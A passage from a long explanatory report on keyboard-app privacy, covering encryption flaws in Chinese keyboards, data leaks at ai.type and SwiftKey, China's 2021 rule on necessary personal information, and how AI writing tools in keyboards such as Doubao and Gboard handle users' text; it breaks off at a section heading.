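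The researchers think history may partly explain why the vulnerable keyboards did not use TLS. All of them first came out before 2013, when TLS was much less common and had well-known problems with the authorities that issue certificates. Chinese developers may also have distrusted standards they saw as Western, or missed advice that circulated mainly in English. Huawei's example is consistent with this, since its engineers are active in international standards work and its keyboards used TLS, but one company is weak evidence.

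None of this fully explains why the flaws lasted until 2023. Tencent and iFlytek switched to TLS quickly once they decided to, so the work cannot have been a major obstacle. The researchers say they are not sure why companies were so slow to change. iOS and Android discourage unencrypted connections, but this did little to correct the problem because apps can request exceptions or use lower-level networking functions that the rules do not cover.

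### Proposals for preventing the next case

Citizen Lab wants app stores to require every keyboard developer to declare either that the app encrypts all the data it sends or that it sends none. Google Play already let developers make the first declaration, but did not require it. Baidu's keyboard was the only tested app available there, and Baidu had not made the declaration. A developer could still lie, but a false declaration would give the store grounds to remove the app and might expose the company to fines or lawsuits.

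Citizen Lab also wants Android to keep keyboards offline by default, as the iPhone does. Users who turned on cloud features would still depend on the vendor's encryption.

The researchers discuss a stricter rule requiring apps to have a special permission to send data outside the system's own TLS functions, but they see serious drawbacks. An up-to-date app may have better encryption than an old phone's operating system, and the rule could burden apps such as Signal that have good reasons to design their own encryption. The rule would also give the operating system easy access to everything an app sends.

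Citizen Lab's recommendation that phone makers audit keyboards before installing them seems easier to carry out. Samsung's engineers could have seen readable text just by looking at their own keyboard's traffic. Citizen Lab also calls for automated tests that could check far more apps than researchers can study by hand.

### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Researchers from Citizen Lab and Princeton University built such a test. Citizen Lab's *WireWatch* (2025) reports that many popular Chinese apps use broken home-made encryption instead of TLS. The study covered 1,699 leading Android apps, 817 of them from Xiaomi's Mi Store and the rest from Google Play. CyberInsider reports that 47.6% of the Mi Store apps and 3.5% of the Google Play apps used non-standard encryption.

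Uren reports in *Chinese Mobile App Encryption is Suspiciously Awful* that researchers examined the nine most common home-made encryption systems and found that eavesdroppers could decrypt traffic from eight. Almost half of the Mi Store apps also failed to check TLS certificates properly. Uren suspects that the Chinese government may be content with this, but offers no evidence that the government ordered it.

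The problem also predates these studies. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2022) found custom encryption in 2,887 of 12,598 Android apps, although its count included apps that encrypted stored files as well as network traffic.

WireWatch examined apps in general and did not retest the nine vendors' keyboards. Its results suggest that the practices behind the keyboard flaws were still common, but they do not show whether the problems that remained in Baidu's and Honor's keyboards in April 2024 have been fixed.

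In November 2026 the security company ESET described real attacks that exploited an insecure connection in Sogou for Windows. ESET's *SlippyNunchucks hijacks Sogou Input Method’s brand promotion mechanism to distribute malware* reports that the attackers interfered with unencrypted traffic from a promotional feature to deliver malware. Tencent patched the flaw in version 16.10, according to The Hacker News' *China-Aligned Hackers Hijack Sogou Input Method DNS Requests to Deploy DarkVigil Backdoor* (2026).

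The case shows how much a partial fix can miss, although these attackers did not intercept keystrokes on their way to Sogou's server. In 2023 Tencent secured the messages that Citizen Lab had reported, and Citizen Lab warned that it had not audited the whole app. Three years later, another part of the keyboard was still using a connection that outsiders could tamper with, and this time attackers are known to have used it.

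### What a language model changes

A language model changes how much an eavesdropper gains when a company uses TLS badly or not at all, though it doesn't weaken TLS itself. If Lena typed her message about the biopsy in Chinese with cloud prediction on, an eavesdropper might collect the pinyin in pieces and have to work out the characters, which software can usually do once it has a few syllables. A single rewriting request would give the eavesdropper the whole draft in characters, and a request for a drafted reply could add Ana's messages.

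In 2023, Sogou's image search already sent the entire contents of the text field after a single tap, somewhat as rewriting tools now do routinely.

Language models also weaken Baidu's argument that home-made encryption saves time. A fraction of a second matters when candidates have to appear between key presses, but much less when the user is waiting for a rewritten paragraph. Kimura's timings showed that large models on servers are slow, so the opening exchange of a TLS connection would add relatively little to the wait.

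If a phone maker builds a customised copy of another company's writing tool into its keyboard, a mistake in the tool's connection could again spread to many phones and remain on some of them after the supplier has fixed it. The keyboard company may also pass the text on to a separate model provider. TLS can protect the text on each connection, but both companies can read it when it arrives.

Citizen Lab's keyboard tests predate ByteDance's Doubao keyboard and Alibaba's Qwen keyboard, so they are not evidence that either is insecure. Testers can apply the same methods to the new keyboards, but they should test the rewriting, reply and voice features as well as ordinary typing. Sogou's promotional feature showed that testers can't assume all of an app's connections are secure because one is well protected.

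## Keyboard companies that collected or leaked what users typed

Encrypting a keyboard's connection protects typed text only until it reaches the company's servers. After that, users depend on how much text the company keeps and how well it secures that text. In 2017, the maker of the ai.type keyboard left a database with information on 31 million people open to anyone on the internet, and the database included some of what they had typed. SwiftKey, GO Keyboard and Gboard drew complaints for other reasons, and in some of those cases the data was about the user or the typing but didn't include the typed words.

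### ai.type's open database

ai.type came from a startup in Tel Aviv. By the company's own count, people had downloaded it from Google Play about 40 million times since 2010. In December 2017 researchers at the Kromtech Security Center announced that they had found one of the company's databases online with no password. Security Affairs' *31 Million of client records belonging to the virtual keyboard app AI.type*, which quotes Kromtech's report at length, puts the number of users at 31,293,959 and the size of the data at 577 GB.

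The technology site ZDNet obtained part of the database and checked it. Its report, which also appears as CBS News' *Popular virtual keyboard app leaks 31 million users' personal data*, describes several kinds of record:

- Each user's record held a full name, email addresses, a location and the number of days the user had had the app.
- Many records added a phone number, the mobile network, and the numbers that identify the handset (IMEI) and the SIM card (IMSI). Many also held details from the user's public Google profile, such as a date of birth and a photo.
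- Several tables listed the apps on users' phones, including banking and dating apps.
- Other tables held 10.7 million email addresses and 374.6 million phone numbers from users' contact lists.

All the records seemed to belong to Android users. The company made money from the free version of ai.type through advertising, so that version collected more data than the paid one.

The ai.type leak included users' contact lists, which exposed people who had never installed the keyboard. Kromtech counted 373 million contacts from about 6.4 million address books, or roughly 58 each. ZDNet could not work out why a keyboard had uploaded the contacts. Have I Been Pwned, a site where people can check whether their details were leaked, reports more than 20 million different email addresses in its entry *ai.type Data Breach*.

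The best evidence that ai.type kept what users typed was a table of more than 8.6 million text entries from the keyboard. ZDNet saw phone numbers, web searches and, in some entries, an email address run together with its password. The company's website had promised that typed text "stays encrypted and private", but the database was not encrypted. The website had also promised that the app would never learn from password fields. That could still have been true, because people also type passwords in ordinary fields, and ZDNet did not establish how the passwords got into the table.

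The table can't have been a complete record of everyone's typing, since it had only about one entry for every 3.6 users. ZDNet said it was unclear how much text the company recorded.

### What ai.type's founder said, and what became of the app

Eitan Fitusi, ai.type's founder, secured the database only after several attempts to reach him. He then described it differently to different journalists. The BBC's *Millions caught in virtual keyboard app data breach* reports that he called it "a secondary database", denied that the company had gathered IMEI numbers and said its data on user behaviour covered only which ads people clicked. In The Register's *Data-slurping keyboard app makes Mongo mistake with user data* (2017), he described "mostly statistical" information about how people used the keyboard and said the firm collected no passwords. Digital Trends' *A popular virtual keyboard leaked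 the personal data of 31 million users* reports that he said the input data helped run the app's prediction engine and could not be connected to a particular user.

Fitusi's statements to the BBC and Digital Trends are hard to reconcile, because a record of ad clicks would not help a keyboard predict words. ZDNet had also examined the data and found IMEI numbers and passwords. Kromtech's Bob Diachenko did agree that the data contained no payment details. None of these reports shows that criminals copied the database, though anyone who found it could have.

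Google removed ai.type from its store in June 2019, as a spokesperson confirmed in Threatpost's *Android Keyboard App Could Swindle 40M Users Out of Millions*. Later that year, the mobile security company Upstream found that the app was loading invisible ads, faking clicks on them and trying to sign users up for paid services. In *Secure-D uncovers suspicious mobile transactions from Android Keyboard app ai.type*, Upstream, whose product blocks this kind of fraud, said it had stopped more than 14 million suspicious requests from about 110,000 devices, and that these requests could have cost users up to $18 million.

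The suspicious activity rose in July 2019, just after the removal. Removing an app from a store does not delete it from phones that already have it. ai.type's maker did not answer Threatpost's request for comment. Threatpost also noted that in 2011, six years before the leak, the app had sent keystrokes to its developers' servers in plain text.

### SwiftKey shows users other people's words

Microsoft's SwiftKey keyboard could back up what it had learned about a person's typing and use it for predictions. In July 2016 some users began to see other people's predictions, including strangers' email addresses and phone numbers. The Register's *No need to panic, says SwiftKey, as email addresses, phone numbers appear* (2016) quotes a user who had never typed German but was getting someone else's German suggestions, and who had lost a personal dictionary built up over almost four years.

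SwiftKey's suggestions revealed enough to identify at least one user. Sophos News (2016), citing The Telegraph, reports that the user received an email from a stranger whose new phone had suggested two of the user's email addresses and some phone numbers during a login. SecurityWeek, citing the same newspaper, reports that a contact list and work-related data were also exposed. These details are second-hand, but SwiftKey acknowledged the fault.

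In a statement reproduced in PhoneArena's *SwiftKey responds to personal data leak mishap, suspends cloud sync*, SwiftKey called the problem an "inconvenience" that "did not pose a security issue" and said it did not affect the vast majority of users. The company turned off syncing and stopped the keyboard from predicting email addresses.

Switching off the service was sensible, but the description is hard to accept, because showing a stranger's email address on someone's screen leaks personal data even if nobody broke in. The statement also did not explain the cause. The symptoms suggest that the sync service mixed up accounts and delivered one person's data to another. Keyboards normally suggest whatever the stored record makes likely, which can include an email address that someone types often.

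### GO Keyboard sends account details

In 2017 AdGuard, which makes ad-blocking software, recorded the web traffic of several Android keyboards. *Go spy, GO! Popular app with 200M+ users crosses the red line* (2017) reports that GO Keyboard sent the user's Google account email address to its own servers without explicit consent. It also sent the user's location and language, the SIM card's IMSI number, and details of the phone and network. The app's description included the promise "We will never collect your personal info".

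AdGuard did not report finding typed text in the traffic, so its comparison of the keyboard to a professional spy goes further than its evidence. It also treated sending the email address as a breach of Google's rule against stealing login details, although an address without a password doesn't let anyone log in.

Both versions of the app downloaded code from a remote server and ran it, which Google Play prohibited. This should worry users more, because whoever controlled the server could have changed what the keyboard did with typed text at any time, without submitting a new version to Google.

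AdGuard reported GO Keyboard to Google. The developer, GOMO, updated the app on September 22, and three days later AdGuard confirmed that the violations were gone. AdGuard's article includes no reply from GOMO. The number of people affected is uncertain. AdGuard says the keyboard had more than 200 million users, while Trend Micro's *GO Keyboard Apps Collect and Send User Data to Remote Servers* lists 2 to 5 million installations for each of its two versions.

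### What Gboard and SwiftKey reported about each word

A 2022 study at Trinity College Dublin examined what Gboard, SwiftKey and a third Android keyboard, AnySoftKeyboard, sent over the network. PlugOS's *What Does Your Keyboard Know About You* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells a privacy product, credits the study to Kamil Swierkosz, supervised by Doug Leith, under the title *How Private Are Android Keyboards?*

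Gboard and SwiftKey used standard TLS encryption, so an ordinary eavesdropper could not have read their traffic. Researchers who control the phone can still decrypt it. For *On the data privacy practices of Android OEMs*, a related study of phones from Samsung and three other makers, Liu, Patras and Leith (2023) installed their own certificate on each phone so that it trusted a computer posing as the destination server. That computer decrypted the traffic, recorded it and passed it on.

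Kaspersky's *What does your Android keyboard tell strangers?* summarises findings that, for every word typed, Gboard and SwiftKey sent its language, its length, the exact time and the name of the app. Both also sent the phone's advertising ID, which lets companies recognise the same user in different apps. SwiftKey also sent counts of the words the user had typed in full, swiped or accepted from predictions. AnySoftKeyboard sent no telemetry.

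This is metadata, which describes the words but doesn't include them. PlugOS writes that the two keyboards sent "far more than just keystrokes", which wrongly suggests that they sent keystrokes too. If Lena typed "Biopsy on Tuesday, please don't tell Mum", the log would contain the lengths 6, 2, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3, the same as for "Dinner on Tuesday, please don't tell Dad".

The metadata can still be sensitive. Liu and colleagues point out that app names and times of use can show when someone sends messages or opens a prayer app or a gay dating app. Kaspersky suggests that a company could also work out who is messaging whom, presumably by matching bursts of typing on different phones, but it doesn't claim that Google or Microsoft did this.

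Gboard users could stop most of the reporting by turning off "Share usage statistics", but they had to find the setting themselves. After the researchers turned it off, Gboard's typing log shrank to one entry, according to a passage quoted in *Question about keyboard*, a thread on the forum of the Android-based system GrapheneOS. The entry recorded that the keyboard had opened, along with the time, the Gboard version, the layout and a few minor details.

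These accounts don't include either company's response to the study. In a blog post about Gboard's features in Android 11, Google stated, "Nothing users type is sent to Google servers." The measurements are consistent with that statement if it refers only to the text, though some users might consider the length and timing of their words part of what they type.

According to Kaspersky, Microsoft's privacy policy allowed SwiftKey to send "small samples" of typed text if a user had an account and left the "Help Microsoft improve" option on. Kaspersky could not say how large the samples were or how SwiftKey chose them.

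### Different failures need different fixes

ai.type needed, at a minimum, a password on its database. That would have done nothing for SwiftKey's users if, as the symptoms suggest, the service itself sent data to the wrong accounts.

SwiftKey could have encrypted each person's data with a key that only their own devices held. A copy that reached the wrong phone would then have been unreadable. The same design would have protected the typed text in ai.type's database. However, a company that uses this design can't study the text to improve its predictions, and a user who loses the key loses the backup.

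Keyboard companies can best protect contact lists and account details by not collecting them. A keyboard doesn't need someone's date of birth to predict the next word. Telemetry is harder to rule out because companies have a fair reason to learn how often their predictions succeed, but they could do this with daily totals instead of recording the time and app for every word.

Outsiders can find some of these failures much more easily than others. AdGuard and the Trinity researchers could detect excessive collection because the data left phones they controlled. Testing a phone would not have revealed that ai.type's database had no password, or that SwiftKey's servers were about to mix up accounts. Kromtech found the database online, and SwiftKey's users saw the mix-up on their own screens.

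### Why stored drafts and prompts would reveal more

A word list leaves out most of the context in which the words were used. If a sync fault had sent Lena's list to a stranger, the stranger's keyboard might have suggested "biopsy" or Lena's email address. A typing memory built for a language model might instead record that Lena has a biopsy on Tuesday and hasn't told her mother. The model could then suggest a fluent sentence containing those facts, and the stranger might send it before noticing that it was about someone else.

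Prompts can also contain what a person decided to leave out of a message. Someone might ask a writing tool, "Tell my manager I'm ill, but don't mention the hospital." Anyone who reads the stored prompt then learns about the hospital. Saved drafts can preserve an angry first version that the writer decided not to send.

Fitusi's defence that the data was "non-personal" would be even weaker for drafts. Even after a company removes the account name, a draft, unlike a count of accepted predictions, still contains the names, places and appointments the user typed.

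The amount of text could also grow quickly. ai.type's 577 GB database averaged about 18 KB per user, enough for roughly 3,000 words of plain English, though much of it was not typed text. Someone who ran five 100-word drafts a day through a writing tool would reach 3,000 words in six days. ai.type exposed the phone numbers of its users' contacts, whereas a leak from a reply tool could expose what those contacts wrote.

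A company can avoid much of this risk by deleting text as soon as its model has responded, or by running the model on the phone. But users can't check from their phones whether a server has deleted their text, and companies have reasons to keep it, such as investigating bad output or training the next model. Quick deletion also can't protect a keyboard's memory of what someone has typed, because that memory has to be stored to be useful.

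## China's 2021 rule on keyboard data and the AI keyboards that followed

Since May 2021, a Chinese rule has required phone keyboards to work for people who refuse to provide any personal information. This reduces the risk of leaks, because a keyboard company can't leak a contact list it never collected. Regulators ordered the Sogou and iFlytek keyboards out of app stores that summer, and both returned to Android stores with an offline mode. The rule is harder to apply to the AI keyboards of 2025 and 2026, because some of them use a large model for ordinary typing as well as for extra features.

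### What keyboards asked for before the rule

In January 2021 Allen Zhang, the head of the messaging app WeChat, suggested that some Chinese keyboards were violating users' privacy. A reporter then tried the three leading keyboards, Sogou, Baidu and iFlytek, for Global Times' *Chinese keyboard apps on the spot over suspicion of privacy violation* (2021). All three asked for the user's location after installation, and Sogou and Baidu also asked for access to contacts. iFlytek's privacy policy listed 11 partner organisations, and the advertising and gaming companies among them had access to the phone's identity and network location.

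One user told the newspaper that she had seen advertisements for skates hours after texting a friend that her son liked skating. This doesn't show that her keyboard passed the message on, since other apps on her phone could have detected the same interest. Customer service staff at iFlytek and Sogou denied that the companies used people's data to target advertising.

Sogou also said users could withdraw their permission and keep using the keyboard. If so, it already offered much of what the rule would soon require.

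### What the rule requires

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the *Provisions on the Scope of Necessary Personal Information* (2021) with the market regulator and the ministries responsible for industry and policing. The provisions came out on March 22 and took effect on May 1.

The provisions define necessary personal information as the information an app needs to perform its basic function, and they list what is necessary for 39 types of app. A map app may require the user's location, starting point and destination, and a messaging app may require a phone number, account details and a list of contacts' accounts.

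In English translation, the rule's entry for input methods lists their basic function as "input of characters, symbols, etc.," followed by "You can use the basic function service without personal information." The basic functions of twelve other types of app, including browsers and e-book readers, can also be used without personal information.

Under Article 4, an app may not deny people its basic functions because they refuse to provide non-essential information. For a keyboard, all personal information is non-essential, so its basic function must work without any. Lena could refuse to give her phone number, location and contacts, and the keyboard would still have to let her type her message about the biopsy.

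The provisions don't specify whether typed text counts as personal information. Lena's message surely should count, at least if the keyboard sends it with something that identifies her phone. On that reading, a keyboard that normally uses cloud prediction must also be able to work without it.

The rule still lets a keyboard ask for data to run additional features, and withhold those features from people who refuse. A national standard published in April 2022 is more explicit about this. According to *《信息安全技术 移动互联网应用程序（App）收集个人信息基本要求》要点解析*, by 段, 蔡 and 胡, it allows apps to collect necessary information and also optional information related to the service.

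The rule also applies only to mobile apps, whether downloaded or preinstalled, so it does not cover keyboards for Windows or Mac.

### The notice, the removals and the return

The CAC began enforcing the rule on the day it took effect. Borak reports in *China’s regulator names 33 apps including Baidu, Sogou, iFlytek, Tencent* that the CAC listed 33 apps from about two dozen companies in a May 1 notice, mostly for collecting data irrelevant to their services. Fifteen were text-input apps, including those of Sogou, Baidu and iFlytek. Seventeen were map and navigation apps, and one was a social networking app. The companies had 10 days to correct the problems or face financial penalties.

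On June 11, almost six weeks after the notice, several keyboards disappeared from Apple's Chinese app store and the Android stores of phone makers such as Huawei, according to The Business Post's *China app stores remove virtual keyboard apps* (2021). Liao (2021) reports in *Sogou, iFlytek Virtual Keyboards Return to App Stores After Being Pulled* that the developers, Sogou, iFlytek and Tencent, had missed the deadline. iFlytek said it had already made the corrections and was waiting for regulators to approve them, which could also be true if it made them after the deadline.

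iFlytek's shares fell 6% that day, which cut its market value by 9.4 billion yuan, according to the law firm Garrigues' *Review on China’s Recent Law Enforcement for Data Protection of Apps*. Many people attributed the fall to the removal. A loss of that size gives a company a strong reason to comply, even if its app is missing for only a few weeks.

By July 21 the Sogou and iFlytek keyboards were back in Android stores. Each had a new "offline mode", which its developer said did not allow the collection of user data. Neither had yet returned to Apple's store, and Tencent's QQ keyboard was still missing from the major Chinese stores.

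Keyboards were a small part of the campaign. Garrigues counts four notices between May 1 and June 11, covering 351 apps of 17 types. The CAC accused 259 of them (74%) of collecting information unrelated to their services, 153 (44%) of collecting or using information without consent, and some apps of both.

### What the offline modes achieved

Within three months, the rule had given Sogou and iFlytek users a mode designed to let them type Chinese without sending data to the keyboard's maker. The regulator had also shown that it would act against some of the most popular apps in the country.

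It is less clear how many people benefited. An offline mode helps only those who know about it and turn it on, and they give up cloud prediction. The removals also didn't affect copies already on people's phones, and Sogou, iFlytek and Baidu had nearly all of the country's third-party keyboard users. The developers said offline mode stopped collection, but Liao doesn't report an independent test of that claim.

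The rule did not end questionable collection either. In its 2023 investigation, Citizen Lab saw Sogou's Android version send a list of every app on the phone. A keyboard doesn't need to know which banking or dating apps someone has installed to suggest characters for "shi", though Sogou may have had another purpose for the list and permission to collect it.

### Why a rule on collection misses bad encryption

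The same investigation found the serious encryption flaws in Sogou, and Citizen Lab later found similar flaws in apps from most of the other vendors it tested. The 2021 rule could not have been expected to catch them. Officials enforcing it have to check what data an app takes, whether the app needs that data for its basic function, and whether the user can refuse, but not whether or how well the app encrypts the data.

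If Lena had agreed to cloud prediction and Sogou had used her pinyin only to return candidates, the company would have followed the rule. A stranger on the same Wi-Fi network might still have been able to read the word "biopsy". A different keyboard would break the rule if it refused to let her type until she agreed to upload her whole address book, even over a secure connection.

Garrigues lists the violations that officials cited in the four notices. Besides collecting unrelated data and failing to get consent, some apps had no way to delete information, no privacy rules, or no complaint channels. None of the listed violations concerns encryption.

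Officials could have used one inspection to check both what an app collects and whether it sends that data securely. A tester often has to record an app's network traffic to find out what it really collects, and would notice if the traffic were readable. That would have been enough to catch Samsung's unencrypted keyboard. Sogou's flaw was harder to find because its traffic looked encrypted, so a tester would have needed to know how to attack the encryption.

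The two kinds of protection overlap, because eavesdroppers can't intercept text that stays on the phone. A working offline mode would have protected Sogou's users from the flaws that Citizen Lab found, but only if they turned cloud prediction off.

### What the Doubao keyboard stores

ByteDance's Doubao keyboard came to the iPhone in November 2025 without user accounts. IT之家's *豆包输入法 iOS 版 1.5.0 新增账号登录，词库定时云端同步* (2026) reports that ByteDance added account login on August 13, 2026, along with scheduled syncing of the user's word list to the cloud. The keyboard had already worked for nine months without a login, so typing doesn't require one.

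Two weeks later, a ByteDance update let logged-in users copy and paste between devices. According to 快科技's *豆包手机输入法v1.5.2发布* (2026), the same update added a tool that shortens, polishes and corrects typed or dictated text.

The word list grows as people use the keyboard. 网易's *40年了，终于不必再迁就输入法了* (2026), a promotional article by the technology outlet Huxiu, describes a writer who dictated the name of a meeting place, 麓汀. The keyboard wrote 鹭汀, which sounds the same. After the writer corrected it once, the keyboard got the name right the next time, and the writer's account could sync the correction from a Mac to an iPhone.

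General word lists lack rare names, which tend to be the most revealing words. If Lena corrects the name of her clinic once, the name may stay in a list attached to her account long after she has deleted the message. The clipboard feature can also move text she never typed, such as a paragraph from someone else's email.

The article recommends offline speech recognition for private or work-sensitive dictation, to reduce reliance on the cloud. It doesn't describe an offline mode for the whole keyboard or make clear whether the transcript can also be tidied on the phone.

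### WeChat's and Baidu's keyboards

Tencent makes two of the best-known keyboards in China, Sogou and the WeChat keyboard, and presents the WeChat keyboard as the more private choice. A promotional article from July 2026, China.com's *跨设备协同、问AI、悬浮键盘…鸿蒙版微信输入法还藏了多少惊喜？*, says the version for Huawei's HarmonyOS does not store what people type, keeps typed text on the device without uploading, scanning or analyzing it, and lets users clear their personal dictionary at any time.

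The blanket promise is believable for ordinary typing, but it can't cover some of the features advertised in the same article. Users can type a few words, tap "AI" and get an answer from DeepSeek-R1 or Tencent's Hunyuan-T1. DeepSeek-R1 is far too large to run on a phone, so the words must go to a server. Users can also sync their word list and paste between devices.

WeChat's syncing doesn't require an account because the user links the devices to each other, so the word list isn't attached to a login. The article doesn't explain whether the data passes through Tencent's servers, or whether Tencent could read it there.

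The App Store privacy label for the iPhone version of Tencent's *微信输入法* lists identifiers and diagnostic data that the app may collect, neither linked to the user's identity. It doesn't list typed text. Developers fill in these labels themselves, and Apple doesn't require them to list data that a server keeps only long enough to answer a request. Tencent could therefore send a user's question to an AI model and still have an accurate label, as long as nobody kept the question after the model answered it.

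Baidu has gone further in adding writing tools. The App Store page for its keyboard, *百度输入法*, advertises an assistant that writes comments and social media posts, a search tool that uses DeepSeek-R1, and a "love master" that improves romantic messages and helps answer them. To write a good answer, a model needs the other person's message, and that person may not use the keyboard. In 2021 the worry about Baidu's keyboard was its requests for location and contacts, but romantic messages may be more intimate than either.

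### Which functions count as basic

In 2021, Garrigues pointed out that the rule did not explain how an app with several functions should separate the basic ones from the extras. Language models have made separating them more difficult.

Some keyboards keep their existing typing engine and add an AI button to the toolbar. The rule is easy to apply to them because typing is the basic function and rewriting is an extra, so the company can refuse to rewrite a draft for someone who won't send it. According to 网易, ByteDance instead built a large model into speech, typing and prediction. A company that did this on its servers could argue that the model is now part of the keyboard's basic function, which can't work without the user's text.

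The argument is weak because the rule defines the basic function by its result, entering characters, and a small model on the phone can do that, though less accurately. But the rule sets no standard for how well the basic mode must work, so a company could comply with an offline mode so poor that hardly anyone would put up with it. This matters more in Chinese than in English because someone typing pinyin depends on prediction for nearly every word.

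It is also unclear how the rule applies to speech. "Input of characters, symbols, etc." could include dictation, which is probably the main reason many people use the Doubao keyboard. The question is less urgent for that keyboard because ByteDance has an offline speech model.

iPhone users who leave Full Access off get a basic mode that doesn't depend on the Chinese rule or the company's promises. Android users have to trust the maker when it says the keyboard will stay offline.

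### Whether typed text trains the models

The 2021 rule also predates the question of whether a company may train a language model on what people type. China's interim measures on generative AI require consent before a company uses personal information for training. It is unclear from the release notes and product pages for the Doubao, WeChat and Baidu keyboards whether typed or dictated text is used for training. Tencent's promise not to analyse typed text would rule out training on ordinary typing on HarmonyOS, but not necessarily on questions users ask the AI.

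The nearest evidence comes from AI assistants, which are separate apps. In late May 2026, researchers at a Chinese newspaper tried several of them on an iPhone for Southern Metropolis Daily's *你发给AI看手相的图，都默认投喂模型了吗？* (2026). They did not examine keyboards. Most of the assistants used people's input for training by default:

- ByteDance's Doubao had training on by default, with a switch in the privacy settings to turn it off. ByteDance said it linked the data only to a random ID.
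- Tencent's Yuanbao had training off until the user turned it on.
- Alibaba's Qwen had it on, and users who objected had to contact the company.
- Baidu's Wenxin offered no way to refuse. Its terms also claimed a right to use data commercially after removing what identified the user.

The same terms may not apply to these companies' keyboards. A company may well treat private messages more cautiously than questions to a chatbot. The survey also gives no evidence that turning off training in the Doubao assistant turns it off in the Doubao keyboard, even though both use a Doubao account.

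The newspaper quotes a legal scholar, Liu Jinrui, who doubts that training on people's prompts by default is legitimate when they contain personal information, even if people can opt out. His objection is stronger for keyboards than for AI assistants, because people use keyboards to write to each other and may not realise that a model is involved.

Chinese guidance says that users should be able to reach the switch for training within four taps of an app's main screen. But people mostly use a keyboard inside other apps, and its settings may be in a companion app that they rarely open after installation. A switch there could meet the four-tap limit and still go unnoticed. It also wouldn't help Ana, who has no settings to change even though a reply tool might read her messages.

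## Gboard's use of screen content and typing history in 2026

On Pixel 11 phones, Gboard can draft a reply using the conversation on the screen and what the user has previously typed. Google calls this feature Personalized suggestions and does some of the processing in its cloud. Outside reviewers found that the cloud system protects text well against rogue employees, but not against a decision by Google as a company to access it. The other people in the conversation cannot control whether Gboard reads their messages.

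### What Personalized suggestions reads

Gboard's earlier writing tools worked on the text in the box where the user was typing. They could proofread it, shorten it or change its tone. According to Google's *Use writing tools with Gboard*, they did this on the phone. In May 2026, Android Authority's *Gboard could soon use your screenshots and chats* reported signs in a test version of Gboard that the app would start reading the screen. The code suggested that this processing might also stay on the phone, but on the Pixel 11, Google uses both the phone and the cloud.

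9to5Google's *Pixel 11 Gboard Writing tools offer ‘Personalized suggestions’ with Gemini Intelligence* describes a new "Suggested" tab that offers drafts in the user's style. Gboard bases the drafts on the text in the box, the user's typing history and a snapshot of the screen, which it takes only when someone uses the feature. The typing history must go back further than the snapshot, but 9to5Google doesn't report how far.

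Users can turn Personalized suggestions on or off from a menu in the corner. While they are on, the older rewriting styles also use text from the screen, so if Lena taps "Friendly", the model may read Ana's messages as well as Lena's draft. Gboard also offers quick replies based on what is on the screen.

The feature works in Google Messages, Google Chat, Line and "other chat apps", in nine languages: English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish. It isn't available in the European Economic Area, although the supported languages include German (Germany) and French (France). 9to5Google reports no explanation from Google for the exclusion.

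### How four typed words became a dinner invitation

In 9to5Google's example, the user types "7 PM Spanish restaurant?" and Gboard drafts the reply "That sounds like a great plan! How about dinner on Thursday at 7 PM ..." The user typed four of the draft's 18 words. The example doesn't include the conversation on the screen, so it is unclear where the other 14 came from.

| Part of the draft | Where it may have come from |
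|---|---|
| "7 PM", "Spanish restaurant" | The user typed it |
| "Thursday" | A message on the screen, the typing history or the model's guess |
| "dinner" | A message on the screen, or the model's inference from the time and place |
| "That sounds like a great plan!" | The model, perhaps answering a plan on the screen and imitating the user's style |
| "How about" | The model's interpretation of the question mark |
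| "the" before "Spanish restaurant" | A restaurant already mentioned on the screen, or the model's assumption that there was one |

If the other person had asked "Are you free on Thursday?", the draft would be a sensible answer and save some typing. If nobody had mentioned Thursday, the model would have made up the day.

The draft could also misread the user's purpose. The user might mean "7 PM Spanish restaurant?" to check an existing plan, but "How about dinner" proposes a new one.

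The user can correct the draft before sending it, but a wrong day is easy to miss if it's plausible. Gboard could help by highlighting dates, names and places that the user didn't type.

### Rambler and what the speaker meant

Rambler, Gboard's tool for tidying dictated speech, can change a message's meaning in a similar way. According to Android Authority's *Gboard is learning to turn your stream-of-consciousness rambling into polished text* (2026), Rambler is meant to capture what the speaker wants to convey instead of transcribing every word. It drops filler words and repetitions, and when speakers correct themselves, it keeps only the correction, so "let's meet Tuesday—no, Wednesday" should become "let's meet Wednesday".

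On the Pixel 11, Rambler shows no text until the user taps a check mark to end the session, according to Li in *Pixel 11’s Gboard Rambler is prompt-based, rather than real-time*, so the speaker can't watch the corrections being made. Waiting makes some sense, because the model can't identify "Tuesday" as a mistake until the speaker corrects it. But someone who dictates for a minute has to compare the result with their memory of what they said.

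Suppose Lena says, "It's on Tuesday. No, don't tell Mum." A person would understand that "no" introduces a request. A model that mistook it for a correction might delete "Tuesday", and the remaining message would still read smoothly.

The published accuracy figures don't measure this kind of mistake well. Word error rate is the number of words a model gets wrong, omits or adds, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. Google's *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe*, about the model behind Rambler, reports rates of 5.04% for non-live transcription and 5.50% for live transcription on FLEURS, a multilingual test. 9to5Google gives lower rates of 2.6% and 4.0%, measured by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

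An error rate of 5.04% would mean about five errors in a 100-word message. However, Rambler is designed to leave out some words, so a word-by-word comparison could count a good edit as an error. The same comparison would count a missing "not" as one error, even if it reversed the meaning. Asking speakers whether the finished message was what they meant would be a better test.

After asking Rambler for an edit, users can undo it or view the full original transcript, as Droid Life shows. This helps only if they suspect a mistake, and reading a long transcript takes up much of the time Rambler saved. They can also switch back to Gboard's older dictation, which Google calls "Standard".

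Rambler relies on the cloud for its polished text. Simons (2026) reports in *Gboard Rambler has a usage limit* that Google has confirmed Rambler switches to an offline mode when the user reaches a usage limit, as it does without a good connection. The offline mode still handles punctuation, capital letters and basic cleanup, but not changes of style or complex spoken edits. Simons doesn't report whether the online mode uses the same sealed cloud as Personalized suggestions.

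Google may also be expanding what Rambler remembers. A setting already lets it use terms from the user's personal dictionary. *Gboard beta hints at a smarter Rambler that learns your words* (Rao and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports signs in a November 2026 test version that Rambler may soon remember corrected words, as well as names from the user's contacts. This should reduce errors in names, but it would also add to the typing memory.

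Microsoft's SwiftKey offers a more limited tool called "AI voice". Gangwar and AssembleDebug (2026) tried it in a September test version for *SwiftKey’s answer to Gboard’s Rambler mode has one big privacy advantage*. SwiftKey downloads a speech model and does all the processing on the phone. The tool adds punctuation and tidies rambling speech, but it works only in English and can't change the tone or style.

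That limit also leaves SwiftKey fewer ways to change what someone meant, though the tool can still delete the wrong words. Gangwar and AssembleDebug didn't measure the tool's accuracy.

### How Google's sealed cloud works

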